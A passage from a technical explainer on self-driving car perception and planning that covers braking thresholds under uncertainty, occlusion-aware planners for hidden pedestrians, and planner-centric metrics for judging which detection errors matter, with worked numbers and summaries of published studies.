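This simple version assumes that braking prevents all of the harm. If braking would only make the impact less severe, C_miss should include only the harm that braking would prevent. In Tempe, Uber's rule was not to brake hard when the car could not avoid a crash, which ignored the benefit of a less severe impact.

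The harm from a false brake also depends on the traffic. Braking on an empty street may only jolt the passengers, but it may seriously injure a motorcyclist a few metres behind, so the threshold for hard braking is higher when one is there. A planner can account for this if it tracks the traffic behind the car, although the Cruise and Zoox crashes show that software can misjudge those road users too.

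Engineers need to check a detector's confidence scores against actual outcomes before using them as the probability p. Without that check, a score of 0.35 may not mean that 35 per cent of such detections are real. The proportion of real detections also depends on how common real obstacles are in a given place. An ambiguous shape on a crossing outside a school is more likely to be a child than the same shape in the middle of a motorway.

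### Small error rates add up

Even a very low error rate produces frequent false braking when a system makes decisions continuously. At ten decisions a second, a car makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in a million leads to a false brake, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience this about once a month. In a fleet of 695,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, it would happen about 25,000 times a day.

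Those numbers illustrate the scale and are not an estimate for Tesla. To limit false braking to once every 10,000 hours, the system could brake falsely in only one of every 360 million decisions. Engineers can't verify such a rate with a few runs on a test track, although the US rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), includes two false-activation tests.

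Real emergencies are rare too, so false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a car meets one real emergency in 1,000 hours of driving and always detects it. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million decisions, it has 36 false alarms in that time, so 1 alarm in 37, or 2.7 per cent, is real. With a cost ratio of 100, the car should still brake on every alarm, but with a ratio of 10 it should brake only if it finds further evidence of an emergency.

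A braking threshold is harder to justify in practice than in theory, because a driver whose car has braked needlessly dozens of times may switch the function off and lose its protection in a real emergency. Designers therefore have to count lost trust as a harm of false braking, even when no one is injured.

### Waiting for confirmation

A vehicle can get further evidence by waiting for another frame. In the earlier example of Autoware's tracker, requiring three detections at ten frames a second adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

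Waiting for several detections in a row before braking can greatly reduce false braking if errors in different frames are independent. Suppose a detector processes 10 frames per second and reports a false obstacle in one frame out of 1,000. A car that brakes on a single detection would brake falsely 36 times an hour. If it waits for three detections in a row, it would do so about once in 28,000 hours.

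But false detections often persist. Suppose each error has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. Of the 36 errors an hour, 29 then last at least three frames, so the rule prevents only about a fifth of them. A car approaching a bridge's shadow at 100 km/h from 60 metres away has it in view for more than two seconds, or about 21 frames, so waiting for three frames hardly helps.

More time helps if it brings different evidence. A lidar can show whether anything is above the road surface where the camera reports an obstacle. Even with a camera alone, a flat shadow and an upright person change differently in the image as the car moves forward. A radar that measures height can show that a gantry is above the car's path. It is therefore more useful for a designer to consider how much new information each extra frame adds than how many frames agree.

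The right waiting time also depends on distance. If a pedestrian appears 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, waiting 0.2 seconds raises the deceleration needed to stop in time only from 2.4 to 2.6 metres per second squared. If she appears 15 metres ahead and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after an existing delay of 0.25 seconds, it hits her at about 10 km/h. Waiting another 0.2 seconds to confirm the detection raises the impact speed to about 26 km/h.

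A planner can therefore adjust how much confirmation it requires before braking. Suppose the odds of a real pedestrian are 1 to 1,000 before any detection, and the detector fires in 90 per cent of frames with a pedestrian and 1 per cent of frames without one. Each detection multiplies the odds by 90, so the probability of a pedestrian is about 8 per cent after one detection, 89 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three. A car that brakes when the probability exceeds 1 per cent should brake after the first detection, while one with a threshold of 50 per cent should wait for the second. The calculation again assumes independent errors, so software that applied it to a persistent shadow would greatly overestimate the probability of a pedestrian.

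### Easing off first

When the car is unsure whether an obstacle is real, it can ease off the accelerator or brake gently while it gathers evidence, then brake hard if the evidence confirms the obstacle.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian who appears 25 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, a response delay of 1.0 seconds led to an impact at about 14 km/h. If the car instead starts braking gently after 0.3 seconds, at 2 metres per second squared, and increases to 8 metres per second squared once the full second has passed, it stops almost 2 metres short of her. If the detection turns out to be false, the gentle braking has slowed the car by only 5 km/h, compared with 20 km/h for full braking over the same 0.7 seconds.

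Gentle braking needs less evidence than hard braking because a false alarm does less harm. Suppose a collision counts as 100 units of harm, a needless hard brake as 1 and a needless gentle brake as 0.01. If hard braking would prevent all the harm of a collision and gentle braking a fifth of it, the car should do nothing when the probability that the obstacle is real is below about 0.05 per cent, brake gently up to about 1.2 per cent, and brake hard above that. The exact thresholds depend on these invented figures, but their order does not, so a doubtful obstacle can justify slowing down at a much lower probability than an emergency stop requires.

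A graded response might also have helped in Las Vegas, where the Zoox vehicle braked harder than necessary with a real cyclist beside it. In July 2026, Honda made a related change to driver-assistance software in some Accord and CR-V cars. The first version of Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a service bulletin, attributed unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". A week later, Honda removed that explanation and described the update as changing when the system slows the car or by how much. Honda gave no technical details or results, so the bulletin does not show whether braking became gentler or whether the change affected missed detections.

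A car that eases off for every shadow makes slow, uneven progress, and each slowdown affects the traffic behind. Even mild braking adds up when a false object persists, as in the effort-based study discussed earlier. If detection scores fluctuate, the car may also brake, release and brake again. Designers can reduce this by setting a lower probability threshold for releasing the brakes than for applying them, but each false slowdown then lasts longer.

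Gentle braking is also of limited use at short range. If a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, even immediate braking at 8 metres per second squared cannot quite stop the car in time, and every tenth of a second spent braking gently adds to the impact speed. To stop in time, the car would have had to slow down before the pedestrian came into view.

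## Planning for pedestrians hidden from view

To slow down before a pedestrian comes into view, a car needs a planner that accounts for the areas its sensors cannot see. A list of detected objects omits a person hidden behind a parked van, and it is the same whether the sensors have found the space behind the van empty or cannot see it. A planner that uses only this list treats hidden areas as empty, so it keeps its speed when no detected object is in its path.

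*Occlusion-aware planning* allows for road users who may be present in hidden areas. The planner needs a record of which parts of the street are occupied, free or unknown. This can be an occupancy grid, a map that divides the road into small squares and marks the state of each one. The planner also needs a rule for how to treat the unknown squares.

Road users hidden from view contribute to crashes. In February 2024, a Waymo vehicle struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck at a San Francisco intersection. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes this crash and two others in which another vehicle blocked the view. It also cites Apple's 2023 report to California's licensing authority, which lists 11 occasions when a safety driver took over because something obstructed the test vehicle's sensors.

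### Stopping within the visible distance

The simplest precaution is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance the car can see. Suppose a person could come into view at distance d in the car's path. With a response delay t and a deceleration a, setting the impact speed in the earlier formula to zero and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

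The table uses a response delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Distance at which a person may appear | Comfortable braking (3 m/s²) | Firm braking (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 12 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 8 m | 22 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 15 m | 31 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 25 m | 41 km/h | 56 km/h |

Increasing the response delay from 0.3 seconds to one second also lowers the limit, from 29 to 20 km/h at 8 metres with firm braking. The same formula gives the limit of about 16 mph calculated earlier for the Santa Monica taxi.

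The designer has to choose which braking rate to plan for. A car that plans for 6 metres per second squared gets past parked vehicles faster but has to brake firmly whenever someone appears, which may be acceptable if that happens rarely. Planning for 3 metres per second squared keeps the ride comfortable even when someone appears, and leaves spare braking power for a wet road or a late detection.

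### Planning for the worst case

One family of methods assumes that a hidden person may be anywhere outside the sensors' view. These methods use *reachable sets*, which contain every position a road user could occupy at a given time. The planner calculates these sets from a map, the car's field of view, and limits on how fast hidden people can move.

The planner first marks every hidden place where a person could be. It then expands this region by the distance a person could cover. If people are assumed to move at no more than 2 metres per second, the region grows by a metre in half a second and may extend into the car's lane. The planner accepts a trajectory only if the car can stay clear of the growing region, usually by stopping before reaching it.

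New observations shrink the region where a hidden pedestrian could be. Suppose the car sees that a six-metre gap between two parked vans is empty, and then a passing lorry blocks the view for one second. Someone behind either van could have moved up to two metres into the gap, but the middle two metres must still be empty. A planner that didn't store the earlier view would have to treat the whole gap as possibly occupied.

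This approach can guarantee that the car avoids a collision, provided its assumptions hold. The version by Nyberg and colleagues requires that the car start in a safe state and that the reachable sets include everything other road users might do. The planner adopts a new plan only if the car will still have a safe fallback at the end of the plan's first step. If it finds no such plan, it uses the fallback it checked in the previous cycle.

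The guarantee fails if a person runs faster than the limit, or if the road is too slippery for the planned braking. It also fails if the perception system misses someone in view, because the planner then treats that person's position as free.

### Why worst-case planners crawl or freeze

The stopping formula assumes that a person appears at a known distance. But someone behind a parked van may step out when the car is 20 metres away, or only 2. No car can stop in every case, but if the person steps out very late, the front of the car may pass before they reach its path.

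Suppose the gap between the van and the car's path is g, and the person moves at speed u. She reaches the path g/u seconds after coming into view at the van's edge. If the car is far enough away, it can stop. If its distance is less than v × g/u, its front passes before she gets there. Between these distances, the front of the car can hit her. This dangerous range disappears only if

v ≤ 2a(g/u − t)

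With braking at 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the highest speeds are as follows.

| Fastest movement the planner allows for | Gap of 1 m | Gap of 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 16 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 2 m/s (fast walking) | 9 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 3 m/s (running) | 1.4 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 4 m/s (fast running) | None | 3 km/h |

A planner that allows only for walkers can pass the van at a reasonable speed. If it also has to allow for a child running at 3 metres per second, the car has to crawl past with a one-metre gap. If the child could be running at 4 metres per second, no passing speed is safe. The car then stops before the van and may stay there indefinitely, because its view doesn't improve while it waits. The speeds in the table rule out only frontal collisions, so a person could still walk into the side of the car.

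In *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues describe this deadlock as a problem for automated shuttle buses, which regularly pass bus stops and crosswalks where other vehicles block the view. They point out that a car sometimes has to edge forward to get the information it needs.

Steering away from the van also lets the vehicle drive faster. In the table, an extra half metre of space more than doubles the permitted speed when pedestrians walk fast. A planner that controls only speed cannot steer away, and a narrow street may not have room to move over.

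### Anticipating what the car will see next

Some worst-case planners drive more slowly or less smoothly than their assumptions require. If a planner considers only the current view, it has to assume that hidden areas will stay hidden throughout its plan, although the car will see more of the road as it advances. It may also not anticipate that the view will soon shorten, for example when the car approaches the top of a hill.

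Nyberg and colleagues address both problems with a planner that builds a tree of possible futures. Every 0.2 seconds, it generates a set of possible speed profiles and works out what the car would be able to see after following each one for a short time. It keeps a profile only if it meets two conditions:

- **Hope:** the car avoids a collision if visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area.
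- **Prepare:** at the end of the stretch, the car still has a safe fallback whatever visible or hidden road users do.

The planner extends the remaining profiles in the same way until they cover five seconds. To limit computing time, it groups them by speed and keeps only the best in each group. It then chooses the profile that best combines a smooth ride with a speed close to the target. The car can therefore continue as if the road ahead will be clear, as long as it can still stop if it isn't.

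The planner was tested on one simulated road with a crest, once with the road clear and once with a stationary car hidden on the far side. The automated car started at 50 km/h and had a target speed of 54 km/h. As the car approached the crest, its sensor range dropped from 50 to 15 metres. It could brake at up to 5 m/s².

The study compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden areas, kept close to the target speed and could not stop in time for the hidden car. The second added a safety filter that checked each plan against possible hidden vehicles. After about two seconds, the filter triggered emergency braking whether or not there was a car ahead. When the road was clear, the vehicle then accelerated sharply until the filter restricted it again. The third, the full tree planner, slowed down earlier and did not need the filter to intervene. It also stopped in time when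 there was a car.

With 15 metres of visibility and a delay of one planning cycle (0.2 seconds), the stopping formula limits the car to about 41 km/h. At that speed, the car takes about 1.1 seconds longer to cover each 50 metres than it would at 54 km/h. This time difference is an estimate, because the experiment compared speed curves on one road and did not measure travel time or a collision rate.

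The results show that better anticipation can remove much of the harsh braking. But the hidden road user was a stationary car directly ahead, so the results don't show that the planner solves the parked-van problem. If the planner has to allow for a person who can run into the lane before the automated vehicle can react, no branch of the tree gives it a safe way past the van.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a related idea to an intersection where other vehicles may be hidden. The planner calculates one trajectory that makes good progress and a more cautious one to fall back on. In an 18-second simulation, a planner that did not account for hidden areas collided with another vehicle, while other cautious planners crossed the intersection but braked more than necessary.

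*OcclusionCBF* (2026) presents a safety filter that can adjust the commands of any planner, and reports a rare test with physical machines, using small wheeled robots instead of cars. One robot drove towards a crossing while a wall hid a second robot that was about to cross its path. With a filter that ignored hidden areas, the first robot reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the hidden area before detecting the other robot, and reached its goal. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but a test with slow robots beside a wall is much easier than one with a car in traffic.

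### Planning with a probability

A worst-case planner responds to a van that could hide a pedestrian in the same way on an empty industrial road as outside a school. Other methods use the probability that someone is behind the van, and usually describe the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information.

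The model contains the possible situations, such as a person walking out or nobody being there, and the actions available to the car. It also describes how each action changes the situation, what sensor readings would follow, and how good or bad each outcome is. Since the real situation is uncertain, the planner keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible situation. It chooses the action with the best expected result, taking later decisions into account.

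The planner updates the belief after each observation. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent probability that someone is behind a van. If the car then gets a view of half the hidden area and sees nobody, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5 per cent

If the car's sensors still cannot see behind the van, the probability should stay at 10 per cent, because detecting nobody there is no evidence that the area is empty.

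To give the planner a starting probability, Zhang and colleagues place imaginary "phantom" pedestrians at the edge of hidden areas and calculate the chance that one will appear. Part of this chance depends on the place. It is highest near crosswalks, bus stops and similar places, and falls linearly to zero with distance from them. The other part depends on how much new ground the car is about to see. If designers expect one pedestrian in every 20 metres of hidden path, revealing another metre adds 5 percentage points. In their evaluation, the planner avoided deadlock even where a large part of the scene was hidden.

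*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) combines a POMDP planner with AEB. The planner slows the vehicle near hidden areas, braking at up to 4 m/s². AEB brakes at up to 10 m/s² if a pedestrian appears and a collision is otherwise unavoidable.

The stopping formula shows why this combination allows higher speeds. The simulation included a 0.2-second delay for tracking and another 0.2 seconds for the brakes. If a person appears 8 metres away, a car that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared can approach at no more than 24 km/h if it is to stop in time. With AEB, the limit rises to 33 km/h.

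The study tested AEB alone, the POMDP alone and the two together in simulated versions of the pedestrian tests used by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. In one of these tests, a child walks out from behind an obstacle. The study also included a scenario with the same obstacle but no pedestrian, because a planner that drove very slowly past every obstacle would do well in the original tests. The car's normal speed was 50 km/h.

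AEB alone could not prevent collisions when the view was poor. The POMDP planner could avoid every collision in the tests, with or without AEB, and its average speed was higher with AEB. When the researchers raised the assumed probability of a pedestrian, the car made fewer emergency stops but drove more slowly on average. They used this drop in average speed, not the delay on a particular trip, to measure the downside of caution. They chose the final settings because these produced no collisions in the tested scenarios, so the zero collision rate does not show how well the planner would handle other scenarios.

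A POMDP can also be too cautious if its model is poor. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a simulation in which a car had to drive around a large parked vehicle just before a crosswalk where a pedestrian was hidden. A simple baseline slowed the car according to how many squares of the occupancy grid were hidden, so the car sped up again as the view improved and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP slowed the car to about 2 metres per second (7 km/h), but the steering software planned a shorter distance ahead at lower speeds and could no longer find a path around the parked vehicle. The car ended up too close behind the vehicle to get past.

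Thornton, as well as Schratter and colleagues, made the calculation much easier by assuming that the car would know the full situation after its next step. Under this assumption, the planner never moves the car forward or sideways just to get a better view. A car often needs to make such movements to avoid getting stuck behind an obstacle.

### Estimating where people are likely to be

Human drivers use clues to judge whether someone may step out. They may slow down for a row of parked cars near a crosswalk, and slow down more if people are walking nearby. A third family of methods is designed to reproduce this judgement or learn it from experience.

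In *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021), Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues estimate the probability that a hidden pedestrian will emerge from five clues: the density of parked cars, the density of visible pedestrians, and the distances to the crosswalk, the nearest parked car and the nearest visible pedestrian. The software converts a weighted sum of these clues into a probability, which it uses to choose between normal, reduced and cautious speed. It slows down at a lower probability if a person could emerge within the car's minimum stopping distance.

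They compared this controller with three simpler ones on a simulated street with a 30 km/h limit. Each drove 1,000 times through a moderately crowded scene.

| Controller | Completed runs | Average deceleration | Average time in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 30 km/h | 652 | 2.13 m/s² | 0.63 s |
| Slows from 30 to 10 km/h near a crosswalk | 856 | 1.05 m/s² | 0.30 s |
| Drives at 20 km/h | 916 | 1.31 m/s² | 0.32 s |
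| Uses clues to choose its speed | 986 | 0.79 m/s² | 0.11 s |

The researchers treat the number of completed runs as a direct indication of collision risk. The controller that used clues was both safer and smoother than one that always drove at 20 km/h, which suggests it slowed down in more useful places. The researchers did not report travel times, so the results don't show how much time this caution added. They chose the weights by hand, and different weights might work better on real streets.

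Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, use *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to reach its goals and to reduce its uncertainty. Their planner rewards both progress without a collision and a better view, so the car may move sideways near a parked vehicle to see past it. The method is also a POMDP, but it is designed to imitate how a careful driver thinks.

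The software estimates whether a pedestrian is present using 100 possible versions of the situation, some with a pedestrian and some without. Two additions make it more cautious. The first keeps the estimated probability of a hidden pedestrian from falling while the area remains out of sight. In an example without this feature, the probability fell to zero, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian. The second makes some of the simulated pedestrians suddenly run, turn back or freeze, so that the planner also accounts for unusual behaviour.

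The researchers ran 600 simulations in which a car approached a large obstacle at 36 km/h. Each pedestrian behaved in one of five ways, such as hesitating, turning back or running out when the car was close. Of the three baselines, one reacted only to visible pedestrians, another slowed to a fixed speed near the obstacle, and the third was a neural network that had learned to drive by trial and error.

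| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Slows to a fixed speed | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Learned by trial and error | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Active inference, starting probability of 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| Active inference, starting probability of 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| Active inference, starting probability of 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
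| Active inference, starting probability of 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

With a starting probability of 0.8, the active-inference car took about 2.1 seconds longer than the purely reactive one. With a starting probability of 0.4, it had less than a third as many collisions as the car that slowed to a fixed speed, and took the same amount of time. Adapting to the situation was therefore more effective than driving slowly. But the times cover only runs without a collision, so each planner's average time comes from a different mix of situations.

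The neural network followed nearly the same path whenever the pedestrian appeared. This worked every time someone ran out suddenly, but often failed when the pedestrian behaved differently. A learned planner's good results in situations that suit its learned behavior are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in other situations.

The test also favored the high starting probability because all five scenarios included a pedestrian. On real streets, nobody steps out from behind most parked vehicles, so a planner that starts at 0.8 would slow down needlessly at nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a separate model could set the probability from the scene, for example by raising it for a bus stopped at a crosswalk, but they haven't yet shown how accurately a model could do this.

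### How much caution is too much?

A planner is overly cautious if it slows the car more than the reduction in risk justifies. Judging this requires comparing the delay with the number of people who emerge. Suppose someone steps out from behind one parked van in 100,000, and slowing down for each van delays the car by two seconds. The total delay is then about 56 hours for every person who steps out. If slowing down prevents a serious injury in many of those cases, the delay seems well worth it. If someone steps out from behind only one van in 100 million, the delay per person rises to more than six years, and slowing down is much harder to justify.

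Delay also grows quickly at very low speeds. Driving 100 metres past parked cars takes 7 seconds at 50 km/h, 16 seconds at 22 km/h and two minutes at 3 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 22 km/h may be barely noticeable on a short street, but driving at 3 km/h could make a shuttle service unusable.

Passengers may care more about how abruptly the car slows down than about how much it slows. On the simulated crest, the safety filter and the tree planner both allowed the car to stop in time, but the filter braked hard and then accelerated sharply. To a driver behind, this would look like phantom braking, which is caused by an error, but the filter brakes deliberately for an area the car cannot see.

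Slowing early and gently gives following drivers more time to react. At 2 metres per second squared, a car takes almost four seconds to slow from 50 to 22 km/h. But there is little direct evidence about the effect on traffic. Koç and colleagues and Chen and colleagues simulated streets with no vehicle behind the automated car, so their experiments could not test whether its caution would lead to rear-end collisions or risky overtaking. Deceleration is also only a rough measure of comfort, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to study how comfortable and acceptable people find the driving.

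### A guarantee or an accepted level of risk

Researchers disagree about whether a planner should guarantee that it avoids hidden road users. Nyberg and colleagues argue that it should, as long as the road users obey traffic rules. They point out that software designed to predict the most likely future often handles rare events badly and may not allow for someone emerging from a hidden area. A guarantee covers such events even if they are missing from the data used to develop the planner.

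Koç and colleagues object that such proofs depend on limits to what people can physically do, which may be too strict in some cases and unrealistic in others. Schratter and colleagues assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, while Chen and colleagues assumed top speeds of 4 to 8 metres per second. In the parked-van example with a one-metre gap, the vehicle could drive at 9 km/h under the lower limit but could not move at all under the higher ones.

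A guarantee that covers only people who obey the rules may also exclude a child who runs out between parked cars, who is one of the people the planner most needs to protect. Koç and colleagues consider a definition of safety seriously flawed if it lets a car ignore other people's mistakes.

The alternative is to set an acceptable level of risk. In *Overcoming Blind Spots*, Moller, Trauth and Betz (2024) argue that automated vehicles should not drive so defensively that they disrupt traffic. Their software adds phantom pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to hidden areas and calculates what would happen if the car met them. The planner then rejects any trajectory that exceeds a chosen limit on the probability of a collision, the *harm* (the probability of serious injury if a collision happens), or the *risk* (the two multiplied together).

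In their simulation of a street with parked cars, the car's lowest speed was 17.5 km/h without any limits, 13.5 km/h when they limited harm to 0.2, and 2.7 km/h when they limited it to 0.1. An accepted-risk planner can therefore make the car crawl, as a worst-case planner can, if its threshold is too strict. This is especially likely when the limit is on harm alone, because such a limit doesn't account for how unlikely it is that anyone is there.

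The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A planner with a guarantee still accepts the risk from anyone who moves faster than the maximum speed it assumes, but its designers don't have to state how large that risk is. Designers who use a risk threshold have to give a number, which others can dispute. That number is only useful if the probabilities behind it are accurate, which is hard to establish for people the car's sensors rarely detect.

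Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulation, often with better perception than any real car has. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car detects and tracks every visible object correctly, and Schratter and colleagues assume that it always detects unobstructed objects. On a real street, a detector may miss a person whose head and shoulders are visible above a parked car. An occlusion-aware planner might then mark her position as free and speed up. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a small margin of the visible area as hidden. This could help with someone at the edge of a parked van, but not with a pedestrian in plain view whom the camera misses at night.

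## Measuring which perception errors change the driving

Many perception errors do not affect the driving, but standard detection scores do not account for this. A missed pedestrian in the car's lane and a missed parked car 50 metres away in another lane each count as one missed object. Researchers have therefore developed scores based on how an error would change the car's plan, or how hard the car would have to brake because of it.

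### What detection scores leave out

*Recall* is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its reported objects that are real. *Average precision* summarises both over a range of confidence cut-offs as the area under the precision-recall curve.

Suppose a street scene contains 20 objects and the detector finds 19 of them. Its recall is 95 per cent whether it missed a pedestrian ten metres ahead or a parked car at the edge of its range.

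Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, demonstrated the problem on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They deleted five distant vehicles from each scene's list of objects in some trials and five nearby ones in others. The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with the accuracy of each detection's position, size, direction and speed, was roughly the same in both cases. It was also roughly the same whether they deleted slow or fast vehicles.

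A detection score can improve while the resulting decision gets worse. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a camera detector at two image resolutions on nuScenes. Among frames where the higher resolution changed both the detection score and the quality of the decision, the two changes went in opposite directions in 32.6 per cent with a simple braking controller and in 50.6 per cent with a learned planner. With the learned planner, the change in detection score was therefore no better than chance at indicating whether the decision had improved.

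### Comparing the plan with and without the errors

Philion and colleagues proposed running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how much the plan changes. They called the score *planning KL-divergence* (PKL):

PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's future position, p is the probability the planner gives to each position, and the sum runs over future moments. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each position given the true objects by the logarithm of its ratio to the probability given the detected objects, then adds up the results. If the detections are perfect, PKL is zero.

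Suppose a car could either stop before a crosswalk or drive onto it. When the planner is given the true objects, it assigns stopping a probability of 90 per cent. If the detector misses a pedestrian on the crosswalk and this probability falls to 10 per cent, the divergence is about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car and the probability falls to 89 per cent, the divergence is about 0.0005.

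The study's planner was a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories to learn where drivers tend to go. It received a map and the objects from the previous two seconds, and predicted the car's position over about the next four seconds.

For one leading detector, the error with the worst PKL was a false detection directly in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. The scene with the best PKL contained several false pedestrians, but they did not affect the car's plan because it was waiting at a red light.

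Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of animated scenes with different detection errors and asked which errors were more dangerous. They used 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, and 79 per cent of the 730 responses agreed with PKL. This suggests that PKL matches human intuition, but the respondents were online workers without specialist training, and some may have misunderstood the task.

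A more basic limitation is that PKL depends on the chosen planner. If the planner ignores people on the kerb, missing them does not change the score, even if a more careful planner would have slowed down. The planner used by Philion and colleagues was not given the car's route. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that it might lack the information to choose between turning left and right at an intersection, even though the turn determines which crosswalk matters.

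PKL can also miss an error that changes the planner's calculations without changing its plan. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a scene in which false objects near the car greatly changed the costs the planner assigned to its options, while the car's behaviour stayed almost the same. These errors had little effect on PKL. That is reasonable for scoring the current manoeuvre, but the planner may have been close to choosing another one, and a small further error could have made it switch.

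### Measuring the effort to avoid a collision

PKL has no physical unit, and a high value doesn't show whether the car would brake too hard or too little. Kaul and colleagues address this in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, the study of braking effort mentioned earlier. Their three metrics don't need a planner.

*Maximum Deceleration Rate* (MDR) applies to missed objects. It is the highest required deceleration during the time the object goes undetected. For a stationary object at distance R and a car travelling at speed v with a response delay t, the required deceleration is

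a = v² / (2(R − vt))

The table applies this to a car travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) with a delay of 0.3 seconds. Each miss lasts just under 0.9 seconds, during which the car covers 7 metres.

| Distance when the miss begins | Distance when it ends | Required deceleration at the start | Required deceleration at the end (MDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 33 m | 0.9 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 8 m | 2.5 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
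| 12.6 m | 5.6 m | 3.1 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

The three misses lower recall by the same amount, but after the first the car can still stop gently, while after the last it must brake about as hard as a dry road allows. If the object is moving, the calculation uses the closing speed and accounts for the object's acceleration.

*False Speed Reduction* (FSR) applies to phantoms, which are detected objects that aren't there. It is the average deceleration a phantom would require multiplied by the time the phantom persists. In one nuScenes scene, the tracker AB3DMOT reported a phantom for 19 seconds, roughly 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 8 metres per second. The required deceleration did not exceed 1.6 metres per second squared in any frame, but the FSR came to 7.2 metres per second (26 km/h).

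FSR measures accumulated braking demand, since the recorded car did not slow down for the phantom. The calculation uses the car's recorded speed in every frame and ignores the speed it would already have lost by braking, so FSR can reach impossible values. The highest in the study was 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h.

FSR is also too high for phantoms that call for braking in only some frames, because the software averages the deceleration over those frames but multiplies the average by the phantom's full duration. If a phantom lasts five seconds and calls for braking at 2 metres per second squared during only one of them, its FSR is 10 metres per second instead of 2.

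*Lateral Evasion Acceleration* (LEA) is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object:

a = 2y / T²

Here y is how far the car still has to move sideways, and T is the time left for steering. Two cars 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres to pass with half a metre to spare. If one is directly ahead of the other, the steering car needs a sideways acceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared with 1.7 seconds left, and 4.6 with one second left.

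In one scene, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's lane for 38 frames. The MDR reached the study's cap of 10 metres per second squared, but the LEA was only about 0.5, so the car could in principle have avoided the vehicle with a gentle lane change. But LEA does not account for whether the next lane is free, and a car that hasn't detected an obstacle has no reason to steer or brake for it.

### How the detectors compared

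Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They counted a miss as critical if its MDR was at least 4 metres per second squared, and a false detection as critical if its FSR was at least 2.5 metres per second. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below these thresholds, so a simple count of errors greatly overstates how many would matter.

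The table gives the results for cars in nuScenes. Each track is one missed or false object followed over time, and the totals add up the scores of all tracks.

| System | False tracks | Total FSR (m/s) | Missed tracks | Total MDR (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

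CenterPoint produced more false tracks than AB3DMOT, but its total FSR was a third lower because its false tracks did not last as long. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, had by far the fewest false tracks and a precision of 0.86. It also missed the most cars and had the highest total MDR, so choosing it for its precision would mean accepting the most demanding misses.

For misses, the effort totals add little to ordinary recall when comparing whole systems. Total MDR ranks the three systems in the same order as recall for both cars and trucks, in both collections. The comparison used a low confidence cut-off of 0.1 for every system, and another cut-off might change the ranking because the same score can mean different things in different detectors.

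The metrics are more useful for finding individual errors worth examining. Of 3,237 missed tracks with an MDR above 3 metres per second squared, 32 per cent had a time to collision of more than 4 seconds, so a search based on short times to collision would have overlooked them. But many of the errors found using MDR were probably harmless.

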